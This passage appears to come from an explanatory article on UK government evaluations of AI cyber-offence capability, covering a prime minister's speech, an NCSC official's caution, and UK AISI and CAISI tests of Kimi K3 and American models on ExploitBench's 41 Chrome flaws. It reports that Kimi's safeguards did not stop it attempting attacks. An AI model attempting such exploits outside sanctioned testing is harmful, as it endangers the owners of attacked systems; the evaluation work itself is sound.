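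The British government also had a use for an alarming result. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the prime minister gave a speech on keeping AI under human control the day before the findings were published, having already received them. Nothing suggests that the speech affected the test, and British officials were careful not to exaggerate the result. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warns against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

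The Kimi K3 result needs checking, but outsiders can check much of it. UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi never gained full control of its target, while the most capable American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. A neutral laboratory could repeat that comparison. The institutes also found that Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. This finding is less useful to a ministry choosing between suppliers, because the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards and so could not compare them with Kimi's.
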